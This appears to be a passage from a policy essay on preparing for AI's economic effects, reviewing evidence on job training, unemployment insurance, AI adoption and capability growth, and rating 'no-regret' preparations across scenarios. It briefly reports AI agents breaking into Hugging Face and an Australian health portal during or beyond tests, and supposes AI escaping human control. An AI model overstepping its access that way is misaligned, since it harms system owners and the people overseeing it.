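The main American programme for people who have lost their jobs offers help with finding work and, for some, a voucher to pay for a course. Researchers tested an earlier version, under the Workforce Investment Act, by randomly limiting which services jobseekers could use. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson et al., 2017) found that one-to-one help from staff raised earnings, but that access to training funds added little or nothing over 30 months. Many people without these funds found training elsewhere, so the trial was a better test of the funding than of training itself. Thirty months is also a short time for trainees to make up the earnings they lost during months of classes.

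Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962, offered much more, but only to people who had lost their jobs because of foreign trade. It paid for training and extended unemployment benefits, which together averaged about $25,000 a year per trainee in the period researchers have studied most closely.

*Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012), the official evaluation, compared participants with similar unemployed people outside the programme. After four years the participants had caught up in employment and earnings, but had not made up for the income they lost while training. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) reports that the evaluation estimated the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant. Many participants finished their training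 during the Great Recession, and the participants may have differed from the comparison group in ways the data did not record.

Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, found a way around the second problem. The Labor Department assigned each group of laid-off workers to an investigator, who decided whether trade had caused their job losses. Some investigators approved far more cases than others handling the same industry, so similar workers could get different decisions by chance. Hyman followed about 300,000 workers for up to ten years and compared those assigned to lenient investigators with those assigned to strict ones.

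People who took up the programme gave up about $10,000 in income while training, but their total earnings over ten years were about $50,000 higher. A third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from more work. The annual advantage faded to nothing by the tenth year, but only in states where training was short. Hyman suspects the skills went out of date, as those of the French technology workers did.

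Hyman estimates a return of between 0 and 9.1 percent a year. At the bottom of that range, the higher earnings only just covered the cost. Hyman counts the extra unemployment benefits as a cost, but they mainly moved money from taxpayers to workers, so the return to society was probably higher.

The programme missed many of the workers it was meant to help. Officials approved none of the 26 applications they received in the first six years. The approval rate reached 81 percent in 1980, then fell below 15 percent in 1981 and 1982 after the Reagan administration became stricter. In the early to mid-2000s, competition from China may have eliminated up to 2 million American jobs. Between 2004 and 2006, the programme covered only about 130,000 workers a year, fewer than 50,000 of whom began training. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022.

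### Training for jobs in one industry

Courses that prepare people for particular jobs that local employers are trying to fill have had much better results. For example, the non-profit Per Scholas ran 15-week courses in information technology in New York. These programmes also teach people how to behave in interviews and at work, help them find a job, and often stay in touch with them and their employers afterwards.

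In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, Katz, Roth and colleagues (2021) examined four randomised trials of such training, with 6,465 applicants in total. Earnings rose by 14 to 38 percent in the year after training. In the three trials with longer follow-ups, people offered a place were still earning 12 to 34 percent more after five to eleven years. The gains came mainly from better-paid jobs rather than higher employment. One provider in New York, which focused on cleaning up pollution, had little effect on earnings.

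The programmes screened applicants with reading and maths tests, drug tests or several interviews, depending on the provider. The comparison group had passed the same checks, so the screening does not explain the higher earnings. But the results may not apply to people who would have failed those checks.

Most people in the trials also had low incomes, many were out of work, and they had never had a well-paid career to lose. Suppose a machinist used to earn $60,000 and can now find only a $35,000 job. A 12 percent gain would bring that to $39,200, still 35 percent below the old salary. A course that counts as a success for a young person on low pay could therefore still disappoint the machinist.

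Both short and long courses produced good results, so length does not explain the difference between programmes. Per Scholas got good results in 15 weeks, while Project Quest in Texas produced lasting gains by helping people through one to three years of college, often to become nurses. Both led to certificates that many employers recognised, in fields where employers were hiring. With a general voucher, the jobseeker has to work out which skills will be in demand. Katz and colleagues also found signs that the training itself mattered. Two providers improved their results after switching from quick job placement to more training.

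These trials can't show how many trainees took jobs that somebody else would have filled. Filling such a job helps the trainee but does little for society. When a hospital can't find enough nurses, however, each new nurse lets it provide more care. Industry training is therefore most useful to society where there is a shortage of workers, and someone has to forecast that shortage correctly.

### Unemployment insurance and its costs

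Unemployment insurance does not depend on such a forecast, because it pays anyone who loses a covered job for an ordinary reason such as a layoff. In the United States it dates mostly from the Social Security Act of 1935. States typically replace about half of a worker's previous pay, up to a limit, for as long as 26 weeks.

Suppose 5 percent of workers claim unemployment benefits in a given year, and each receives half their usual pay for 15 weeks. The benefits would cost about 0.7 percent of all wages. If a new technology tripled the number of claims, the cost would rise to about 2.2 percent. The government can fund these benefits without predicting whether accountants or drivers will lose their jobs, but it needs enough money in reserve for a bad year. Many states used up their reserves during the 2020 pandemic and had to borrow.

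Unemployment benefits protect families' living standards. Gruber's *The Consumption Smoothing Benefits of Unemployment Insurance* (1997) estimated that American families cut their food spending by about 7 percent when the head of the household lost a job, and would have cut it by 22 percent without the benefits.

Unemployment benefits also lead some people to stay out of work for longer. In Germany, where older workers could claim benefits for longer, Schmieder, von Wachter and Bender (2012) found that each extra month of entitlement added only three or four days to the average time out of work. Some American estimates are larger. Some people may use the extra time to look for a more suitable job, but taxpayers have to fund the extra benefits and the economy loses some work.

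Leibenluft argues that help for people displaced by AI should mostly come from programs open to anyone who loses a job, whatever the cause. It was hard to prove that imports had closed a factory, and it could be harder to prove that AI caused a layoff when the firm is also cutting costs or losing customers. It would also be unfair to give a well-paid analyst who lost a job to AI more help than a cleaner whose employer went bankrupt.

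But unemployment insurance runs out, and displaced workers may earn less for years. Trade Adjustment Assistance included a smaller scheme for this problem, wage insurance, under which workers aged 50 and over who took a lower-paid job could get part of the difference in pay, up to a total of $10,000. According to Leibenluft, a study that compared people just above and below the age limit found that the offer raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percent in the first two years. It also raised earnings by a total of $18,000 over four years, and the scheme brought in more for the government than it cost. Wage insurance may therefore suit older workers, who gained little from retraining in Germany, as long as jobs are available.

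### New firms in the computing era

Whether such jobs exist depends partly on new employers. Esposito and Zhang divided American firms into those operating before 1978 and those that first hired someone in 1978 or later. By 1998 the older group had 5.7 million fewer jobs than in 1978, while the newer group had 45.7 million, or 42 percent of all payroll employment. In an average year between 1982 and 1998, brand-new firms added 2.8 million jobs and existing firms lost about 1 million.

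Those totals don't show that computers caused either change. Old firms close and new ones open in every period, so the newer group would have gained a large share of jobs over 20 years even without the personal computer. To look for an effect of technology, Esposito and Zhang compared 84 industries by how much of their work new automation patents covered.

| Effect of one standard deviation more exposure, as a share of the industry's 1978 jobs | By 1982 | By 1998 |
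|---|---|---|
| Jobs at established firms | −5.0 points (±3.6) | −9.4 points (±12.9) |
| Jobs at newer firms | +0.8 points (±2.5) | +5.9 points (±14.1) |

Brackets show approximate 95 percent margins of error. Only the early loss at established firms is clearly different from zero. The estimates for 1998 suggest that new firms eventually replaced about 60 percent of the jobs that established firms in exposed industries had lost, but the true share could be anywhere from none to all. The evidence for the early losses is therefore much stronger than the evidence that new firms later made up for them.

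The data also track firms rather than people, so we cannot tell whether a clerk who lost her job at an old insurance company in 1982 found another at a software firm in 1990, or whether her daughter took that job instead. The experience of telephone operators suggests that the daughter often had the better chance of getting it.

### AI and hiring in late 2026

The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US estimated in November 2026 that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause. The measured fall is less than half of the 1.5 million, so the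 estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the pre-pandemic trend would have continued.

Studies of young workers point more directly to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who documented the fall in employment among young software developers, also found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell 16 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. The fall was concentrated where AI does the work rather than helping a person do it. Esposito and Zhang cite a similar calculation by Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, which put the gap at 20 percent for the youngest workers by August 2026 and 7 percent for workers of all ages. Firms that had adopted AI were nonetheless growing faster than those that had not.

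Other researchers have found no effect. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) used official records to rule out an average change of more than 2 percent in pay or hours two years after workers adopted AI chatbots. Esposito and Zhang compared 72 American industries up to early 2026 and found no clear evidence that industries more exposed to AI had lost more jobs at existing workplaces or created more at new ones.

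These findings can all be true. If workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations make up 3 percent of an industry's staff and their number falls by 16 percent, the industry loses only about 0.5 percent of its jobs. Esposito and Zhang's industry comparison could easily miss such a loss, because its margin of error is more than seven times as large. The Danish study covers people who already had jobs, so it could not show whether firms were hiring fewer beginners. It also ends before AI agents became common.

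There are also early signs of new work. Two studies that Esposito and Zhang cite found that 10 to 20 percent more firms were starting up in industries where AI is most useful to founders. But many of these firms are small, and the additional jobs have not yet shown up in payroll figures by industry.

So far, beginners in exposed occupations seem to be losing more from AI than experienced staff, whereas older operators lost the most from dial telephones. These findings are hard to compare because Feigenbaum and Gross counted young women with any job, while the AI studies count young people in particular occupations. A graduate who becomes a nurse because nobody will hire her as a programmer adds to the loss measured in the AI studies, even though she has a job. Researchers need to follow whole groups of graduates, whatever work they do, to find out whether young people are adapting as they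 did in the 1920s.

If AI's main effect is that firms hire fewer beginners, most existing help won't reach the people affected. Someone who has never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance and has no employer to retrain her. Year Up, one of the programmes in Katz and colleagues' review, comes closer to what she needs. It gives people aged 18 to 24 six months of classes followed by a six-month internship. In a trial, those offered a place were still earning 34 percent more in the fifth year than those who weren't. But the trial took place before generative AI, and the programme mainly prepared people for entry-level jobs in technology and business, so the same courses might raise earnings less now.

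## Which lessons carry over to advanced AI

Most preparations that paid off depended on particular conditions. Courses like Year Up's, for example, raised earnings because employers still wanted beginners. Four such conditions recur from electricity to the web. People could move to work that machines could not do, as young women did when telephone companies stopped hiring operators. Change was slow enough for latecomers to learn from pioneers, as British factories did with electricity. Some assets, such as power stations and fibre conduits, stayed useful after their first owners went bankrupt. People could repair most failures, including software that mishandled the year 2000. If one of these conditions does not hold for advanced AI, the preparations that relied on it may fail.

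### Whether people can move to other work

Machines have taken over tasks for centuries, and people have so far found new ones. Esposito and Zhang cite an estimate that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018, and 74 percent of professionals, had job titles that did not exist in 1940. General schooling was valuable partly because it prepared people for jobs that nobody had yet thought of.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, examines when wages could stop rising as automation advances. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task a person can. The paper's model ranks tasks by complexity and assumes that machines gradually become able to do harder ones. In the model, wages can keep rising if enough harder tasks always remain, but they collapse if human ability has a limit and machines reach it. Wages can also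 fall earlier if automation displaces workers faster than new investment can employ them.

Nobody knows which case applies to AI. Esposito and Zhang cite an estimate that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80 percent of American workers, and at least half of the tasks of about 19 percent. Kishtainy stresses that much of the economy is physical work, such as cutting hair or soothing a toddler, and reports that William Nordhaus tested the conditions for a runaway takeover by machines and found most of them far from met. But physical work offers limited help to displaced accountants, because if a million of them retrained as hairdressers, hairdressers' pay would fall.

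### How fast AI is spreading

Esposito and Zhang compare the spread of four technologies, dating each from the first product people could readily use. They date electricity from the power line between Niagara and Buffalo. The table combines their figures with David and Wright's estimate for factories in 1919.

| Technology and measure | Start | Early share | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors, share of factory power | 1896 | 10% after 8 years | just over half after 23 years |
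| Computers, share of workers using one | 1977 | 25% after 7 years | 46% after 16 years |
| Internet, share of workers using it | 1995 | 16% after 2 years | 42% after 6 years |
| Generative AI, share of workers using it | 2019 | 33% after 5 years | 45% after 7 years |

By this measure, AI is spreading at work about as fast as the internet did and more than twice as fast as the personal computer. The comparison may understate AI's speed because it counts from the 2019 release of GPT-2, which few people used. Counted from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, AI reached 45 percent of workers in about three and a half years. But fast early growth can stall, as it did for the internet, which 42 percent of workers used in both 2001 and 2003.

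Firms are adopting AI more slowly than their staff, but they are speeding up. The share of American employers using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to 10 percent in October 2025. When employers were asked more broadly about AI in any part of the business, 17 percent reported using it in November 2025 and 24 percent did eleven months later.

These shares measure how many people use AI, not how much they use it, so a worker who asks a chatbot one question a week counts the same as one who leaves several AI agents running overnight. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it helped with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours, according to *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. People who use AI probably use it more heavily now.

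The speed of change matters because people need time to adjust. Esposito and Zhang simulated a 50 percent improvement in AI's efficiency, along with a fall in the effort needed to start new projects. When the improvement arrived overnight, paid hours fell by 4.6 percent at once and took about three years to recover. When it was spread over seven years, hours never fell more than 0.23 percent below their starting level. The simulated improvement was modest, so this result cannot show what would happen if AI could do most mental work.

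### How fast AI is improving

AI's abilities have grown much faster than its use. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, cites tests by METR, which evaluates AI models. In March 2024 the best models succeeded roughly half the time on software tasks that took a person about 4 minutes. By February 2026 they had the same success rate on tasks that took about 12 hours. A model that fails half the time still needs close checking, and software is easier to test than most work.

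Task length grew from 4 minutes to 12 hours in 23 months, doubling about every three months. Fist and colleagues give slower rates, with software abilities doubling every seven months and cybersecurity abilities every five, possibly because their figures cover a longer period. Over two years, task length would grow about 11-fold if it doubled every seven months and about 250-fold if it doubled every three. At either rate, a curriculum built around what AI cannot do today could be out of date before the first students graduate.

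Progress could speed up further if AI does more of the research that improves AI. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as increasingly integral to research at the leading companies. Nobody outside those companies knows how much of the work AI does, because the law mostly doesn't require them to disclose it.

Public tests of AI's research ability have given mixed results. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan report that expert reviewers firmly rejected papers that AI agents produced on open-ended AI research questions. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) found that one model, Claude Opus 5.5, chose experiments more efficiently than the best of 24 experts on eight open-ended tasks. A separate coding agent ran the experiments, so the test measured judgement about what to try next. That judgement is a large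 part of research, though writing a good paper requires more.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes tests for whether AI still follows the pattern of past technologies. One is whether AI systems materially improve their own training without human oversight. Another is whether schools, courts and labour markets can adapt over years or are overwhelmed by changes within months. Judging by the adoption figures, these institutions still have years to adapt, but the task-length figures suggest they may have fewer than they had with computers.

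### Assets and repairs

Much of what companies are buying for AI, especially chips, will age faster than the power stations of the 1920s did. The Hindustan Times opinion article *Today's AI infrastructure could be toast tomorrow* (2026) adds that customers may stop renting AI once it is cheap enough to own and run themselves. This is speculation, but such a shift would hurt the owners of large data centres even if demand for AI kept growing.

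A published AI model can remain available after its developer shuts down, since anyone can keep a copy, but it becomes less valuable as better models appear. Publishing is also risky because a developer that later finds a harmful ability in the model can't recall every copy.

The evidence on repairs is mixed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. In June, another OpenAI agent had breached an Australian government health portal, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age (November 2026). Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor. People could therefore still contain these failures, but the delay in Australia would have been much more serious if the agent had been doing lasting damage.

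Reporting rules may not close such gaps. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that limits in the EU's reporting requirement could leave similar incidents unreported. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) finds a related weakness in AI companies' safety policies, which prepare companies better to decide whether to release a model than to respond when the assumptions behind that decision fail.

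Slow adoption of AI gives little protection against attacks that use it. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. A country could therefore have only months to protect its hospitals from these attacks, even if it has decades to retrain its workers.

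### The dispute over AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which would still be an enormous change. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to reorganise their work around it, and argue that each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go. A program can master chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades because each larger trial on real roads had to be safe. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that as AI takes over more tasks, people will spend more of their time telling it what to do and checking the results.

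Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is Paul David's account of factories that took forty years to benefit from electricity. This example is weakened by Fiszbein and colleagues' finding that productivity rose soon after cheap power arrived. Since most American workers can already get AI cheaply, that finding suggests AI will bring gains faster than David's account implies. The North Carolina cotton mills fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument better, because only the mills that converted completely gained much.

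The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees about how long these limits will last. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within 2 to 10 years AI will start improving itself in a loop, and that the resulting models will overcome the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* also expects that machines that can do most valuable mental work, at a fraction of the human cost, would eventually bring a completely new economic system. Korinek has warned that societies may have only a few years to adapt.

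Another critique, *AI is not normal technology*, argues that a gradual start does not show that AI will keep behaving like past technologies. That is right, but a gradual start is not evidence that AI will stop behaving like them either.

In November 2025 members of both camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They defined "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best people. They all expect AI to behave broadly like a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They agreed that if it arrived within a decade, the result would not be normal at all, because AI would also be better than people at moving to new tasks.

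The three AI Futures forecasters disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about when strong AGI will arrive and whether laboratories can build it. The forecasters gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would need long experience in the real world, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

One of their shared forecasts is already out of date. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but in August 2026 Fist and colleagues wrote that AI regularly made breakthroughs in mathematics. This supports the view that AI's capabilities will advance faster. It is weaker evidence about how quickly AI will change hospitals, because a new way of running a ward has to be tried on patients, whereas a computer can check a proof.

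Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that his framework holds unless something like AI self-improvement causes a sudden break. For now, AI adoption fits his view and the growth in AI's abilities fits his critics' view, so anyone preparing for AI has to allow for both.

### Eight preparations in three scenarios

The table rates one preparation from each kind of bet in three scenarios. With slow spread, AI takes decades to spread through the economy. With fast automation, AI can do most mental work more cheaply than people within about ten years and stays under human control. With a severe accident, AI causes a disaster or escapes human control, and governments shut down or restrict much of it for years, but society survives.

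Each rating is a judgement based on the historical evidence. It compares the step with doing nothing, from the point of view of whoever pays for it. For public programmes, that means the public as a whole.

| Preparation | Slow spread | Fast automation | Severe accident | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn one field well and practise checking AI's work | Large gain | Small loss | Small gain | Robust |
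| Train many more engineers to adapt AI to each trade | Large gain | Loss | Small loss | Bet on slow spread |
| Redesign a firm's work around AI | Gain | Gain | Loss | Bet against an accident |
| Build AI data centres ahead of demand | Loss | Large gain | Loss | Bet on fast automation |
| Train teachers before giving pupils AI tutors | Gain | Small gain | Small loss | Robust |
| Fund several rival ways to test and control AI | Small gain | Large gain | Large gain | No-regret |
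| Protect hospitals, power grids and other crucial systems | Gain | Gain | Large gain | No-regret |
| Build up unemployment insurance reserves | Small gain | Gain | Gain | No-regret |

Hospitals and power companies already face hackers and equipment failures, so backups and quick repairs are worthwhile even if AI spreads slowly. They remain worthwhile as AI runs more of the equipment, and they would help most in an AI accident. The rating covers only crucial systems, because checking every office computer would repeat the least useful part of the year-2000 repairs.

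If AI spreads slowly, research on testing and controlling it would make ordinary products somewhat more reliable. If automation happens fast, companies and regulators would urgently need to know which systems they could trust. Research done before an accident might prevent it or limit the damage. These ratings assume that agencies drop failing methods and avoid funding only projects that share one doubtful assumption, as DARPA's Strategic Computing programme did.

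Larger unemployment insurance reserves would help a little even if AI spreads slowly, because recessions will happen anyway and unused money stays in the fund. If AI automates jobs quickly, the reserves would support many more people, but temporary benefits cannot replace a career. If AI became unavailable after an accident, the reserves would help workers whose employers had to close during the outage.

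If AI spreads slowly, knowing a field well enough to catch AI's mistakes should stay valuable for decades. Narayanan warns that people who rush to make money before AI replaces them could miss the best time in history to build skills. If automation comes fast, people might never recoup the fees and time they spent on study, although the knowledge would still have some use outside work. After an accident, employers would need people who could do the job without AI.

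The Pakistani experiments with teachers and tablets are the reason for putting teachers first, and they support expecting a gain if AI spreads slowly. If automation is fast, children would still need to learn to read and reason, but those skills would earn them less. If an accident made the tutors unavailable, most of the money would be wasted, but the loss would be small because Estonia's pilot cost little per person.

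If Ding is right, a country with many ordinary engineers would gain a great deal from AI spreading slowly. If AI automated work quickly, it could adapt itself to each trade, and the engineers' skills would go out of date, as those of the French technology workers did. After an accident, there would be fewer AI systems to adapt, though some engineers could help investigate and repair the damage.

If AI spreads slowly, a firm that redesigns its work should gain once it gets through the costly first years. If automation comes fast, the firm would have to redesign again, but orderly records and procedures would let it hand work over to AI sooner than its rivals. An accident would leave it depending on systems it could no longer use. If it kept a way to work without AI, it would lose little, and the redesign would count as robust.

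If advanced AI spread slowly, a data centre's chips would age before enough customers arrived, although users would get cheap computing. If it automated work quickly, it would bring the demand investors are hoping for. If an accident led to restrictions, the centre could sit idle while its owner still had to repay the debt.

The last column would look different if the accident killed most people or left them permanently powerless. Insurance and job skills would be worthless, and only steps that had made the accident less likely would have been useful.

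### Published proposals

"No-regret" has become a popular phrase in AI policy. In September 2025 a forum in the US Capitol considered "no-regrets" actions the government could take, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026).

Narayanan and Kapoor sort policies into four groups and call three of them "no regret". These three cover protecting democratic institutions, building expertise in government, and defences such as early warning systems and whistleblower protections. The fourth group includes open models and competition between regulators, which would spread power if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and acknowledge the risk.

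The joint statement with the AI Futures forecasters supports much of the same list, including independent audits and more government expertise. Support from people who disagree so strongly about the future is good evidence that the case for a policy does not depend on one forecast. But the statement gives no budgets, and whether a policy is worth having depends on its cost.

*AI Preparedness*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, is more ambitious. Evaluators rated more than forty policies against five scenarios, from a plateau in AI progress to a takeoff in which AI automates its own development. They kept twenty, including hiring AI experts at close to industry pay, unifying Europe's capital markets and creating a "CERN for AI" with its own large computers.

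Several of these policies are robust at best. CFG rates unified capital markets as politically difficult and less urgent if progress slows. A large public computing centre needs the same kind of demand as a private one. CFG's scenarios treat an accident mainly as a trigger for international cooperation, so the ratings don't fully test how each policy would cope with the damage.

CFG also warns against adopting only some of the twenty policies, because they depend on one another. That is a weakness, since a robust plan for an uncertain future should still do some good when half of it fails. If each policy had a 90 percent chance of going ahead, independently of the others, all twenty would go ahead only about 12 percent of the time.

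The American proposal is narrower. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. Its 23 recommendations have to meet five criteria, one of which is that each must cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if AI never automates its own research.

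Some recommendations easily meet that criterion. The paper proposes giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates AI models, at least $84 million a year. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together expected to spend about that much on buildings and equipment every hour in 2026. Other recommendations look more like bets, such as those in one area of the plan that aims to extend the American lead over China to gain time for managing risks. This could help if the United States used the time well, but it could also make China race harder and trust American proposals less.

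The appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe* separates the two kinds of policy more clearly, listing 19 measures it calls no-regret and 12 that depend on how fast AI develops. It gives a 5 percent chance that progress plateaus, a 50 percent chance that it continues at its current pace and a 45 percent chance that it accelerates. Narayanan and Kapoor think such estimates have no sound basis, but stating them at least lets readers see which forecast the 12 conditional measures rely on.

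### Whether cheap steps are too small

Steps that never lose money are usually cheap, and cheap steps may do little in a catastrophe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends investments that are useful across scenarios, but acknowledges that many of them may not be ready in time if the shortest forecasts are right. The AI Futures forecasters expect most ways of controlling AI to fail once it is far more capable than people, unless researchers have worked out how to give it the right goals.

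The objection holds against the no-regret test but not against minimax regret, which can favour very expensive steps. Suppose an accident would cause 100 units of damage. A small programme costs 1 and prevents 10 units, and a large one costs 10 and prevents 60. Each cell shows the payoff, with the regret in brackets.

| Choice | No accident | Accident | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 (0) | −100 (50) | 50 |
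| Small programme | −1 (1) | −91 (41) | 41 |
| Large programme | −10 (10) | −50 (0) | **10** |

The small programme would count as no-regret if it had side benefits worth just 1, while the large one would need side benefits worth 10. But the large programme has by far the smallest maximum regret, and it has the best average outcome if the chance of an accident is above 18 percent.

Climate researchers have found the same pattern in detailed models. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), a policy chosen to limit regret cut emissions faster than one chosen for the best average result, and the most robust policy ended carbon emissions by 2050. Doing too little about climate change led to much larger regrets than doing too much.

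The comparison with climate change is limited because cutting emissions clearly reduces warming, whereas large steps on AI might do harm of their own. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that keeping powerful AI in a few hands would create single points of failure, and that enforcing this restriction would require ever wider government powers. In the example, minimax regret would favour the small programme if the large one did more than 31 units of harm in a world without an accident, on top of its cost of 10. How much to do therefore depends heavily on the side effects of the large steps, which are about as uncertain as the accident itself.

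Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from harm, but admit that governments have invested little in it. Building resilience takes money and co-operation from many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies with a single order. The cheap steps may therefore be inadequate partly because governments have not taken most of them.

A government can also prepare for a large step without taking it yet. *Radical Optionality* argues for building the institutions now, so that officials can act once they know more about what AI can do. Fist and colleagues want agreed danger thresholds, with plans to move researchers and computing power away from the riskiest work if AI crosses one. This approach costs little if AI spreads slowly, and it leaves a stronger response available.

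Relying on a warning works only if it comes early enough. If a system takes three years to build and the warning comes six months before the danger, work has to start two and a half years before the warning. CFG makes the same point about its takeoff scenario, in which Europe would already need to have its capacity in place.

The preparations that take longest are therefore the most urgent. Governments can pass a law within weeks in an emergency, but developing the technology to enforce it takes longer. Rival countries would need a way to check each other's data centres before they could trust an agreement to limit AI, and Fist and colleagues report that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world are working on one. Hiring several hundred more would waste little money if nobody ever needed the result.
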